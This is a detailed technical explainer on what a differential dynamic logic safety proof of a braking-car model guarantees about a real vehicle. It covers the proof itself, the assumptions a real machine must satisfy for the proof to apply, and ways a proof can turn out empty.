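# What a differential dynamic logic safety proof guarantees about a deployed physical system

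## What is proved: a model of a braking car, step by step

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for proving statements about hybrid systems, in which a computer controls a physical machine, such as a car or a train, by making decisions at separate moments while the machine moves continuously. An engineer writes a model containing the control rules and the equations of motion, then proves that no run of the model reaches an unsafe state. The result is a theorem about the model, and it applies to the machine only while the machine behaves as the model allows.

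André Platzer introduced dL in 2007 as an extension of dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt devised in 1976 for ordinary programs. Platzer later built the theorem prover KeYmaera X with Nathan Fulton, Stefan Mitsch, Jan-David Quesel and Marcus Völp. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) lists uses that include the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, obstacle avoidance for ground robots and the US Federal Railroad Administration's train control model. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies dL and KeYmaera X to the controller of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars.

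### The car as a hybrid program

A car travelling at speed v on a straight road is a distance d from a stationary obstacle. The engine can accelerate the car at up to A, the brakes slow it at B, and the controller runs at least once every T seconds. The model contains only these symbols, but for illustration, let v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s.

In dL such a model takes the form of a hybrid program, a short program that mixes control steps with differential equations:

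```
(
  (  ?(d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT));  a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)
     ∪
     a := −B  );
  t := 0;
  { d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
)*
```

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) is a tutorial for the predecessor of KeYmaera X. It develops nearly the same program through a series of simpler ones, with a stop sign in place of the obstacle. Its controller has one more option, which lets a stopped car stay stopped. The safety proof succeeds with or without this option.

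The simplest construct is the assignment, such as `a := −B`, which sets the acceleration `a` to full braking. Control steps take no time in a hybrid program, so the car doesn't move while the controller computes. It moves between control steps, while the controller is inactive.

The statement `a := *` assigns an arbitrary real number to `a`, representing a decision that the model leaves open. The model attaches no probabilities to the possible values. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) stress in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, their work on a surgical robot, that a theorem about such a program has to hold for every value the choice could produce, not just on average.

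A question mark introduces a test. If the condition is true, the run continues unchanged. If it is false, the whole run is dropped from the analysis, including the part before the test. So `a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)` means "any acceleration the car is capable of". A failed assertion, by contrast, halts a program with an error. Nobody executes a hybrid program, so dropping a run does not require undoing anything. Quesel and colleagues advise modellers to write tests that fail only when the real system could not have behaved that way either.

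The semicolon puts two programs in sequence, and `∪` allows either of two programs to run. Here the first alternative begins with a long test, the guard. When the guard is false, runs that take this alternative are discarded, so the controller can only brake. The braking alternative has no test, so the controller may always brake.

The line in curly brackets is the plant, the physical part of the model. A prime marks a rate of change: distance shrinks at the speed v, speed changes at the rate a, and the clock t advances at rate 1. After the `&` stands the evolution domain constraint, a condition that must hold throughout the motion. The motion may end at any instant while the condition holds, and it cannot continue past the point where the condition fails. The part v ≥ 0 is there because the equation v' = −B, left to itself, would bring the car to a halt and then send it backwards, which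 brakes do not do. The part t ≤ T, with the reset `t := 0` just before, guarantees the controller a turn after T seconds at the latest. It may also get one sooner. (In the Autoware controller that Ishii modelled, the default value of T is 0.03 s.)

The star after the last bracket is the loop: control, then motion, repeated any number of times, including none.

### The theorem

A state assigns a number to each variable, and a hybrid program relates starting states to end states. The box operator, written `[α]P`, means that P holds after every completed run of the program α. The diamond operator, written `⟨α⟩P`, means that at least one run of α ends with P true. A formula is valid if it is true in every state.

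With the program above abbreviated to `car`, the theorem is the validity of

v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B) → `[car]` d ≥ 0

The formula means that if the car starts with enough room to brake to a halt, it never passes the obstacle. Stopping with the bumper exactly at the obstacle (d = 0) counts as safe. The box requires the car to be safe at the end of every run. Since the loop can stop after any number of rounds and the motion can stop at any instant, every moment of a journey is the end of some run, so the box also rules out a collision partway through.

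The term v²/(2B) is the braking distance, since a car that brakes at B from speed v stops after v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2. At 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s², that distance is 40 m. Platzer (2012) shows in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that, for v ≥ 0 and B > 0, the braking car stays short of the obstacle if and only if d ≥ v²/(2B). The theorem therefore excludes only cars that start too close for any controller to stop them in time.

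A car that never moves would also satisfy the box formula. A diamond formula can rule that out. Platzer's version of the example, in which the limit is a stoplight, also states that for any point on the road, the light can be placed so that some run takes the car past that point.

### Where the guard comes from

The starting condition is enough to justify braking, so the only difficulty is deciding when the car may do anything else. If the controller could react at the exact instant the remaining distance falls to v²/(2B), the guard would be almost trivial. Quesel and colleagues prove that version first, then abandon it as a description of a real car because it would need a sensor that measures continuously.

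With readings at intervals, a controller that accelerates now may have no chance to correct itself for T seconds. The car must then have room for T seconds of full acceleration followed by a complete stop from the higher speed. The first part takes

vT + AT²/2

and leaves the car at speed v + AT, from which it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B). Multiplied out, this braking distance is v²/(2B) + (A/B)(vT + AT²/2). The sum of the two parts is the guard:

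d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

With the numbers above, the car covers 2.01 m in one cycle of acceleration and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 40.804 m to stop, for a total of 42.814 m. The car may therefore accelerate when the obstacle is 45 m away, but not when it is 42 m away. Braking immediately at 42 m would stop the car with 2 m to spare, but accelerating for one cycle would leave 39.99 m, less than the 40.804 m it needs to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s.

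The margin added to the plain braking distance to cover the delay must grow with speed. It is 2.814 m at 20 m/s and 5.614 m at 40 m/s. Quesel and colleagues point out that a fixed margin fails because the theorem is meant to hold for arbitrarily large values.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) derives the same condition automatically. Its model is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track, with the starting condition and the guards left blank. The software fills in the starting condition by computing where braking forever is safe, which gives the braking distance. It fills in the guard for acceleration by computing when one cycle of acceleration preserves that condition. The result is the guard above, but with a strict inequality because the train must stop short of the limit. The software returns "true" as the guard for braking, which means braking is unrestricted.

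### A controller that leaves the decision open

The control part of the program is a control envelope, which permits every action that its guards admit and does not pick one, so nobody would install it as a controller. A single proof can therefore serve many controllers. One manufacturer may tune for comfort and another for energy use. Kabra and colleagues note that this approach makes verification feasible for industrial controllers too complex to verify directly, since the envelope has to model only what matters for safety. A car that always brakes would also be safe, but it would be useless as transport. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) similarly leaves the choice open so that a neural network may learn to balance braking against other goals.

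The envelope above applies a single guard to every acceleration between −B and A, so it rules out some safe actions. With 42.5 m left at 20 m/s, it forbids coasting, although one cycle of coasting would use 2 m and leave 40.5 m for a stop that takes 40 m. A separate guard for coasting, d ≥ v²/(2B) + vT, would allow this. Of two envelopes that are safe from the same starting states, Kabra and colleagues rank the more permissive one higher. They also require at least one action to be available in every state the envelope covers, which holds here because braking is always available.

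### The proof

A loop that may run any number of times calls for induction. The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives one cycle and implies safety. For the car it is the braking distance again,

d ≥ v²/(2B),

together with v ≥ 0 and the assumptions about A, B and T, which no step of the program disturbs. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the same invariant for the decision module of an automated vehicle.

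**Start.** The invariant is one of the theorem's assumptions, so it holds before the first cycle.

Suppose the invariant holds and the program runs for one cycle. The rules of dL break the program into parts. A sequence `[α; β]P` becomes `[α][β]P`. A choice `[α ∪ β]P` becomes `[α]P ∧ [β]P`, because a choice is safe only if both alternatives are. A test becomes an assumption, so the proof may rely on the guard in the first branch of the choice. An assignment becomes a substitution, and the arbitrary choice of a becomes "for all a". Finally, the solution of the differential equation replaces the equation, for every duration s from 0 to T, which leaves only algebra.

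In s seconds the car travels x = vs + as²/2. This is never negative, since the car does not reverse. Its new speed is v + as, so its new braking distance is

(v + as)²/(2B) = v²/(2B) + (a/B)x

The spare room, d − v²/(2B), is the distance that would be left if the car braked now. The distance to the obstacle has fallen by x and the braking distance has risen by (a/B)x, so the spare room has fallen by (1 + a/B)x.

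If the controller brakes, a is −B and the factor 1 + a/B is zero, so the spare room doesn't change and the invariant still holds. If the controller takes the other branch, a is at most A and s is at most T, so the spare room shrinks by at most (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT). The guard on this branch requires that much spare room, so the invariant holds here too.

In the running example, a car at 45 m has 5 m of spare room. One cycle of full acceleration uses 2.814 m of it and leaves 2.186 m. The car is then moving at 20.2 m/s, and the guard requires 2.842 m of spare room to accelerate again, so the car must brake in the next cycle.

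**Safety.** A braking distance is never negative, so d ≥ v²/(2B) implies d ≥ 0.

KeYmaera X carries out the same argument mechanically. Mitsch gives a proof script for a smaller car model in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, where a single command names the invariant and splits the goal into branches for the parts of the induction. Quantifier elimination then handles the remaining algebra. This procedure can decide every statement of this kind about real numbers, but in the worst case its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Finding the invariant can be the hard part. No algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems, so for difficult models a person has to supply the invariant. Quesel and colleagues recommend writing it into the model, where it also documents the design.

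A failed proof attempt can also show which condition is missing. Quesel and colleagues removed the guard from a simplified version of their car, dropped the starting condition on braking distance, and tried to prove the car safe. The attempt stalled on a formula that, after some rearranging, is the missing braking condition. The prover also returned a counterexample in which the car starts 23 m before the sign and is 75.79 m beyond it a tenth of a second later. Its starting speed is 986 m/s, nearly three times the speed of sound, which the assumptions did not rule out.

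### Any trip length, any parameter values

The proof uses induction, so it holds for any number of cycles, including the 36,000 in an hour's drive with a cycle every 0.1 s. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, count this among dL's main advantages over many methods that compute the set of reachable states.

The proof uses only the signs of A, B and T, so it holds for other values with the same signs. It therefore also covers a lorry that brakes at 3 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and has a controller that may take half a second to respond. For this lorry, the guard comes to about 80.2 m at 20 m/s.

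A simulation fixes one starting state, one sequence of decisions and one set of parameters in advance. Kouskoulas and colleagues compare simulation to evaluating individual test cases. One unsafe run is enough to show that a design is unsafe, but Platzer observes that no finite number of safe runs can show that it is safe when there are infinitely many possible states.

An engineer could plausibly allow for the distance covered during the delay but forget that the car is then going faster, and write the guard as d ≥ v²/(2B) + vT + AT²/2. At 20 m/s this guard requires 42.01 m, but the safe distance is 42.814 m. A simulation at 20 m/s exposes the error only if a control cycle begins with the car's distance in that 80 cm range and the controller then accelerates hard for almost the full tenth of a second. The proof always fails at the second step, because the guard omits (A/B)(vT + AT²/2), the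 extra braking distance due to the higher speed.

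## List what the theorem assumes about the machine

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, state exactly when a proof about a model carries over to a machine. Write ρ(α) for the transition relation of a hybrid program α, the set of its pairs of starting and end states. Let γ stand for the real machine and α* for the verified model, loop included. The proof carries over if

ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*)

so every change of state in the machine must be one that the model could also have produced. This condition is model compliance.

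It is enough for the machine's pairs of starting and ending states to be a subset of ρ(α*), because the box formula guarantees that every pair in ρ(α*) that begins in a permitted starting state ends in a safe one. The loop also lets engineers check compliance one cycle at a time. If the model can produce the change from 0 to 0.1 s and the change from 0.1 to 0.2 s, it can produce both in a row.

### Harmless and harmful differences

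The guarantee still holds for a car whose controller never accelerates at more than 1 m/s², or always brakes 10 m earlier than it must, because that car uses only some of the transitions in the model. It also holds for a car whose controller runs every 0.05 s, because T = 0.1 s is only an upper limit.

The guarantee fails if the controller sometimes takes 0.2 s. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 42.814 m from the obstacle, where the guard just permits acceleration. After 0.2 s of full acceleration it has 38.774 m left but needs 41.616 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s. The impact is faster if the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5 and the car starts braking 40 m away at 20 m/s. It then needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s.

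The theorem also excludes cars with stronger brakes than the model assumes. If the model sets B = 5 m/s², a car that slows at 6 m/s² makes a transition the model does not contain, even though it stops sooner. Compliance with the model is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. An engineer can repair the model by letting the braking branch choose any deceleration of at least B, with `a := *; ?(a ≤ −B)`. The factor 1 + a/B from the proof is then zero or negative, so the spare room never shrinks and the old invariant still works.

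### Why nobody can prove compliance for a real car

Inclusion between two programs can be proved as an ordinary theorem. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses an extension of dL in which α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach from the current one. An axiom then implies that any box property of β also holds for α. A manufacturer could use this to show that a detailed model of its controller fits the envelope.

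Mitsch and Platzer rule out this kind of proof for a real car, however, because nobody knows the physical system precisely. As Platzer says in his lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, there is no source code for physics. Adding tyres and suspension to the model would not solve the problem. An engineer might prove that the finer model fits the simple one, but would then have to ask whether the car fits the finer model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that formal verification can show that a model has no bugs, but not that it is realistic. The evidence that the car fits the model has to come from measurements beforehand or from runtime monitors during operation.

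Ishii took such measurements for the Autoware controller by recording simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district, cutting the recordings into short windows and testing each window against the conditions of the verified model. With tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, 83.9% of the windows met every condition in a simple simulator, and 77.3% did in a more detailed one. In all of those windows the vehicle also reached its target within the tolerances. About a tenth of the windows failed the starting condition.

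Some of the other failures involved acceleration. The software limits its own commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, and Ishii set the model's bounds at 1.5 m/s² to allow for outliers, but some values still reached 2.5 m/s². Ishii also based T on observation, using 0.03 s, the longest control step in the recordings, although the software's own limit is 0.06 s. A simulator is itself a model, so these percentages don't show how well a real vehicle would fit.

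### Reading the assumptions off the formula

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, write their driving models in a form that makes assumptions easier to find:

init → `[(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*]` guarantee

Here `env` is the car's surroundings, `aux` is the ordinary driving software, `ctrl` is the safety controller, and `plant` is the physics. The program `car` has no `env`, so nothing in the car's surroundings acts in the model.

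An assessor can start with the **initial conditions**, on the left of the formula. For the car, the important one is d ≥ v²/(2B). Platzer says that the proof prevents anyone from forgetting a condition it needs, but that the conditions may be too restrictive for anyone to turn the system on.

The **bounds on constants** are A ≥ 0, B > 0 and T > 0. The proof holds for every value with those signs, so it doesn't depend on the brakes of a particular car. An engineer chooses a specific value, such as B = 5, when writing the guard of the installed controller. The safety guarantee for that car therefore assumes that its real brakes achieve at least the value in the guard on every road the car will use.

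For each **test**, the assessor has to decide whether it constrains the controller or the outside world. The guard constrains the controller, and a programmer can enforce it. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* also has a test that constrains the outside world. It lets the stopping point change in every cycle, but only to a place where the car can still stop. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Selvaraj and colleagues observe, no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car. But tests that remove too many runs can make the proof vacuous, which means it is valid but useless.

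An **evolution domain constraint** can describe physics or a trigger that hands control to another part of the system. The car has one of each. The condition v ≥ 0 is physics, and it fails if the car slides backwards on a steep, slippery road. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving* uses this condition to refine the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designs the system. The condition t ≤ T is a trigger, and it holds only if the computer runs the controller on schedule.

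The **differential equations** also make assumptions. The equation d' = −v assumes that the car drives straight at a stationary obstacle. The equation v' = a assumes that the car takes on the commanded acceleration instantly and exactly, whatever the slope, wind or load. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* uses the same idealisation in its automated-driving model and acknowledges that disturbances and delays often make exact tracking difficult in deployed systems.

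A less obvious assumption is that **whatever the program never changes** stays constant, because a variable keeps its value until some statement alters it. Nothing in `car` alters B, so in the model the road cannot turn wet halfway through the journey. The distance d changes only through the car's motion, so no pedestrian can step out 20 m ahead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that quantities irrelevant to the model and its safety condition may change freely, such as the temperature of the water in a tank whose level the system controls. For quantities that do matter, they show how to add a check that the value stays the same.

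Finally, the list should state **what each variable measures**, because no formula can establish this. KeYmaera X treats d as a number without a unit or a reference point. Ishii's model defines the vehicle's position as the midpoint of its rear axle, while the robot models of Mitsch and colleagues treat the whole robot as a single point and add its size to the obstacles. If the car's distance sensor sits 1.5 m behind the bumper and the software uses the raw reading as d, a car that stops at d = 0 has gone 1.5 m too far. The guard also tests the same d that the differential equation changes, so the model assumes a sensor without error.

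### Owners, evidence and signs of failure

Each assumption needs someone responsible for it. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* turns the assumptions of its braking model into requirements on separate components. The ordinary driving software must keep its acceleration requests within the stated bounds. The component that assesses the traffic must report a stopping point at least one braking distance ahead. If both do so, the safety controller must issue a safe acceleration, and the vehicle's motion control must carry it out.

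The requirement on traffic assessment leads to a requirement on the sensors. At 100 km/h, the top speed of the driving feature in that paper, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 77 m to stop, so its sensors must detect an obstacle at least that far away. If the brake engineers later find they can guarantee only 4 m/s², the sensor engineers need to know that the required detection distance has risen to about 96 m.

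For assumptions about other road users, the engineering association IEEE (2024) gives guidelines in its recommended practice 3321 for choosing values for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, updating them as a traffic scenario unfolds and validating the choice. However, *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026), a paper on road safety, cautions that hazard analysis cannot guarantee that assumptions stay valid once a system is in use. Each entry therefore also needs a sign by which its owner would notice that the assumption had failed.

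For the braking car, the list could look like this:

| Assumption | Place in the model | Owner | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car has room to stop when the system takes over | d ≥ v²/(2B) at the start | Activation software team | Tests of the check before activation | Activation with less than the braking distance left |
| The brakes achieve at least B for the whole journey | B in the guard; no statement changes B | Brake engineers | Full stops on the worst permitted surface, with worn tyres and a full load | A full stop with deceleration below B |
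| The brakes reach B at once | `a := −B` and v' = a | Brake engineers | Recorded time from command to full deceleration | Deceleration lags behind the command |
| Acceleration never exceeds A | a ≤ A and v' = a | Drivetrain engineers | Full-throttle runs, including downhill | Measured acceleration above A |
| The controller runs at least every T seconds | t ≤ T | Software engineers | Worst-case timing analysis | A gap longer than T in the log |
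| The controller accelerates only when the guard is true | The guard | Control engineers | A proof about the code, or a controller monitor | Acceleration while the guard is false |
| The obstacle stands still | d' = −v | Perception engineers | Traffic recordings from permitted routes | Distance shrinks faster than the car's speed explains |
| No obstacle appears within the braking distance | No statement assigns a new value to d | Perception engineers and route planners | Sensor-range tests and traffic recordings | A sudden drop in d between cycles |
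| The controller knows d and v exactly | The guard reads d and v directly | Sensor engineers | Comparison with surveyed distances and reference speeds | Two sensors disagree |
| d runs from the front bumper to the nearest point of the obstacle | Only in the written definition of d | Systems engineer | Measured position of each sensor on the car | Contact while d is above zero |
| The car never rolls backwards | v ≥ 0 | Whoever defines the permitted roads | Gradient and grip surveys | Wheels turn backwards |

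Taken literally, the theorem covers no real car, because two of these assumptions are always false: brakes take time to reach full force, and sensors have some error. Engineers can account for some deviations by choosing cautious values for the constants. For instance, Mitsch and colleagues define their reaction-time bound to include sensor and actuator delays as well as computing time. They handle uncertainty about the robot's position differently, by adding it to the model and proving safety again.

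### What the theorem does not claim

Even if every assumption in the table held, the car might never arrive, because the box formula does not require it to move. Mitsch and colleagues separately prove that their robots can reach a goal, using the diamond operator. A machine that complies with the model may still lack a diamond property proved for the model, because the installed controller may never take the run that reaches the goal.

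The postcondition d ≥ 0 concerns a single distance. A car can satisfy it while leaving the road, or while a lorry runs into it from behind during the hard braking on which the proof relies. To cover another hazard, an engineer has to add it to both the model and the postcondition, and this usually requires further assumptions. The ground robots of Mitsch and colleagues illustrate the cost:

- Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. It assumes that obstacles never move.
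- Passive safety allows obstacles to move and requires only that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. It assumes a known maximum speed for obstacles. A robot can satisfy it by stopping right in the path of something that has no room left to avoid it.
- Passive friendly safety also requires the stopped robot to leave the obstacle room to stop. It assumes that the obstacle's minimum braking and maximum reaction time are known as well.

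For an obstacle with speed V, braking b and reaction time τ, the extra room is V²/(2b) + τV. A cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and reacts within one second needs 10 m to stop. A robot that stops 3 m in front of the cyclist is passively safe, but most people would blame it for the resulting crash.

A prover cannot check whether a postcondition captures what people mean by safe. Platzer warns that a correct proof may therefore establish the wrong property. Counting d = 0 as safe may be acceptable for a concrete wall, but not for a child. Because the formula is precise, people can see what it permits and object to it. An informal requirement such as "avoid collisions" leaves more room for misunderstanding.

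The theorem also gives no probability of a crash, but it implies an upper bound if the failure rates of its assumptions are known. When all the assumptions hold, the car cannot hit the obstacle, so the probability of hitting it is at most the probability that at least one assumption fails. If each of the eleven assumptions in the table fails on at most one journey in 10,000, at least one fails on at most 11 journeys in 10,000. This holds even if the failures are related, for instance because rain affects both brakes and sensors. The failure rates have to come from tests and operating records, and the bound is too low if the list omits an assumption.

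## Check that the proof is not empty

If a program α has no completed runs, the box formula `[α]P` is true for any P, because no run ends in a state that violates P. A safety theorem is also true if no state satisfies its starting condition. KeYmaera X correctly accepts a proof in either case, and its output looks the same as it does for a useful theorem.

In the extreme case, a model has no runs. A model can also keep most of its runs and exclude only those in which a bad controller would crash the car. The prover cannot detect this by itself, because whether a missing run matters depends on what the real car can do.

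### Ways to empty the braking-car theorem

**Starting conditions can contradict each other** even when each is sensible on its own. Suppose an engineer adapts the theorem to a motorway assistant with B = 5 m/s². The assistant works only at 25 m/s or more, so she adds v ≥ 25. Its sensors have a range of 50 m, so she adds d ≤ 50. But the theorem already requires d ≥ v²/(2B), which is at least 62.5 m at these speeds. No state satisfies all three conditions, so the theorem holds for every controller, including one that always accelerates.

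**An impossible test** inside the program has the same effect. Quesel and colleagues give the example `?(a² < 0)`, which no real number passes. In the braking car, a sign error could turn −B ≤ a ≤ A into B ≤ a ≤ −A, which is also impossible. If this test is in the accelerating branch, the car can only brake fully, and the theorem holds whatever the guard is. If the test comes just before the motion, no cycle can finish, and the only remaining run is the one where the loop repeats zero times and nothing happens.

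Quesel and colleagues recommend using simple bounds that some value obviously satisfies and including a controller branch without any tests. The car's braking branch has no tests, but the proof can still be empty if the choice between branches is followed by a test that can never pass.

**An assumption hidden inside the loop** is harder to spot. Suppose the engineer puts `?(d ≥ v²/(2B))` at the top of each cycle, as a reminder that the car needs room to stop. At the start of the journey, this condition is a fair assumption. Inside the loop, it removes every continuation in which the controller has already used up the room. A much weaker guard is then enough for a proof:

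d ≥ vT + AT²/2

This one-cycle guard checks only that the car cannot reach the obstacle before the controller runs again. At 20 m/s it requires 2.01 m of clearance, although the car needs 40 m to stop.

A car that starts 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and accelerates fully has 40.96 m left after two cycles, but needs 41.616 m to stop. The test at the start of the third cycle fails, so the modelled run ends there, 0.2 s after it began and well before the crash. A real car with this controller could keep accelerating until it was about 2.4 m from the obstacle.

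**A missing clock reset** also shortens journeys, because without `t := 0` the condition t ≤ T limits the whole journey instead of one cycle. If t starts at 0, the model covers only 0.1 s of driving, so the one-cycle guard is again enough for a proof.

**A test after the loop** limits which end states the formula checks. The formula `[car; ?(v = 0)] d ≥ 0` covers only runs that end with the car at rest, so proving it does not show that the car stops in time. A moving car that always accelerates never comes to rest, so it satisfies the formula. Similarly, a test `?(t = T)` after the motion restricts the check to the ends of full cycles. This is harmless for the braking car because it cannot reverse, but a car that drifts out of its lane and back within one cycle would pass the check.

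### Evolution domains that forbid the crash

An engineer might add d ≥ 0 to the evolution domain because distances are never negative. The motion then cannot continue past the obstacle, so the theorem holds even for a controller that consists only of `a := A`. A car that starts 40 m away at 20 m/s reaches the obstacle at 23.7 m/s, but the theorem still holds because d = 0 counts as safe and modelled time stops before d can become negative.

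*The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) gives the general rule that the box formula for a differential equation is trivially valid if the evolution domain lies inside the safe region.

The mistake is easy to make because evolution domains can also legitimately serve as triggers for the controller. In *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, Platzer (2013) gives the example of a ball that a paddle must keep at or below height 5. The controller should hit the ball downwards when it is between heights 4 and 5. To ensure that the controller cannot miss this event, he adds h ≤ 5 to the domain, alongside h ≥ 0 for the floor. The safety formula 0 ≤ h ≤ 5 is then valid, but only because the model prevents the ball from rising above 5, even though nothing in the air at that height would stop a real ball as the floor does.

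Platzer repairs the model by splitting the motion into two cases, h ≤ 5 and h ≥ 5. The controller still runs at height 5, but the ball can now fly higher if the controller acts wrongly. The new formula is false because the controller can hit the ball twice in a row at height 5 without any time passing, and the second hit sends it upwards again. The earlier proof did not reveal this error. The formula becomes provable once Platzer lets the paddle act only on a ball that is not already falling.

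Quesel and colleagues show the same problem in a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. When the evolution domain includes the speed limit, they can also prove the property for a controller that always accelerates. When they add a second region for speeds at or above the limit, they can still prove the property for the original controller, but the formula for the accelerating one is no longer valid.

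The two regions must share their boundary. If they were v < 30 and v ≥ 30, for example, a car accelerating from 29 m/s could never pass from the first to the second, so time would stop again just below the limit.

### An obstacle that moves out of the way

Selvaraj and colleagues found errors that arise from combining reasonable conditions, whereas the earlier errors each involve a condition that an attentive reader could question on its own. Their model runs the surroundings (`env`), the ordinary driving software (`aux`), the safety controller (`ctrl`) and the physics (`plant`) in turn. The car starts at rest and must never pass a stationary obstacle.

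Write x for the car's position, c for the obstacle's position and b for ordinary braking. In every cycle, the surroundings choose c afresh, subject to one test:

`env`:  c := *; ?(c − x ≥ v²/(2b))

The test excludes obstacles that appear too close for any controller to avoid. The driving software then requests an acceleration between −b and A. The safety controller accepts the request if the one-cycle guard holds, here c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2. Otherwise it brakes harder than b.

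KeYmaera X proves this controller safe with the loop invariant x ≤ c. The controller is nevertheless faulty, as one cycle with these numbers shows:

- The car is at rest at x = 0 and the obstacle is at c = 1 m. The cycle lasts T = 1 s, with A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s².
- The driving software requests 1.8 m/s². The guard requires 0 + 2/2 = 1 m, which is exactly the distance available, so the safety controller accepts.
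- After one second the car is at 0.9 m and moves at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 m to stop and has 0.1 m.

In the next cycle, the test in `env` requires at least 0.54 m between the car and the obstacle. Every continuation in which the obstacle stays at 1 m fails the test and is discarded. In the continuations that remain, the obstacle jumps to 1.44 m or further, and the car is safe. A real obstacle would stay at 1 m, and a car braking at 3 m/s² would hit it at about 1.6 m/s.

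Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, because its bad decisions force the environment to cooperate. A runtime monitor that checks the assumption about the obstacle would not help much, because it would raise the alarm at 0.9 m, after the unsafe decision.

The same problem occurs in reactive synthesis, where software constructs a controller from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the requirement holds". A controller can satisfy this specification by making the assumptions false.

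#### The first condition

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this with an extra condition on the loop invariant. Let s be the physical state, e the variable that the environment sets, and J(s, e) the invariant. The analyst must also state a relation R(e, e₁), which specifies the changes from e to e₁ that the environment must always be free to make. For the obstacle, they choose c ≤ c₁, so the obstacle may stay where it is or move further away.

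The usual induction step requires, for all s and e,

γ:  J(s, e) → `[env; aux; ctrl; plant]` J(s, e)

The extra condition requires, for all s, e and e₁,

ρ:  J(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → `⟨env⟩`(e = e₁)

In words, the tests in `env` must not block any change listed in R from any state in the invariant. Their first theorem is that γ and ρ together imply, for all s, e₀ and e,

J(s, e₀) ∧ R(e₀, e) → `[aux; ctrl; plant]` J(s, e)

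The program in this formula no longer contains `env`, so the rest of the cycle must preserve the invariant after every change in R without relying on the environment's test. This holds because, by ρ, some run of `env` makes the change from e₀ to e, and, by γ, the rest of the cycle preserves the invariant after every run of `env`, including that one.

The faulty model fails ρ with the invariant x ≤ c. The car at 0.9 m satisfies this invariant, but `env` cannot leave the obstacle at 1 m. Selvaraj and colleagues then try the stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x), which means that the car has room to stop. Now ρ holds, but γ fails, because the invariant is true at the start (0 ≤ 6) and false one second later (3.24 ≤ 0.6).

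No other invariant can make the proof work. Any invariant must include the state at rest, because that is a permitted starting state. It must then also include the state one second later, by γ. But ρ requires that the obstacle be able to stay at 1 m in that state, which the test rules out.

In the corrected model, the guard also counts the distance that the car needs to stop after the cycle:

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

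This is the braking car's guard in another notation. In the example it requires about 1.67 m, so the safety controller rejects the request and the car stays at rest. With the stronger invariant, KeYmaera X proves both γ and ρ.

The corrected model also fails ρ with the weak invariant x ≤ c. A failed check can therefore mean either that the controller is faulty or that the invariant is too weak, and the analyst has to try a stronger invariant to find out which. The environment assumption is often a good candidate, as it is here.

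### A safety controller with nothing to do

In the second error, the model keeps the one-cycle guard and also assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. The test in `env` already ensures that the obstacle is at least that braking distance away, so the car cannot reach it within the cycle, whatever the safety controller decides. KeYmaera X again proves the model safe with the invariant x ≤ c, but the proof gives no evidence about the safety controller.

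Under the added assumption, the car never moves, because the model starts it at rest. At rest the braking distance is zero, so the driving software may request only zero acceleration or full braking. The assumption is less restrictive at speed. In the running example, a car at 20 m/s covers about 2 m per cycle and has a braking distance of 40 m, so the software may request any acceleration up to A.

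An analyst might look for this kind of emptiness by proving that at least one cycle can run and end safely:

init → `⟨env; aux; ctrl; plant⟩` guarantee

Selvaraj and colleagues point out that this formula is provable for the faulty model too. The parked car satisfies it.

#### The second condition

A more direct check deletes the safety controller. If

χ:  J → `[env; aux; plant]` J

is valid, the invariant survives without the safety controller, so the proof has not tested it. Selvaraj and colleagues prove χ for the faulty model with J as x ≤ c. To rule out the error, the analyst has to prove the opposite, that some state in the invariant has a run of `env; aux; plant` that leaves it.

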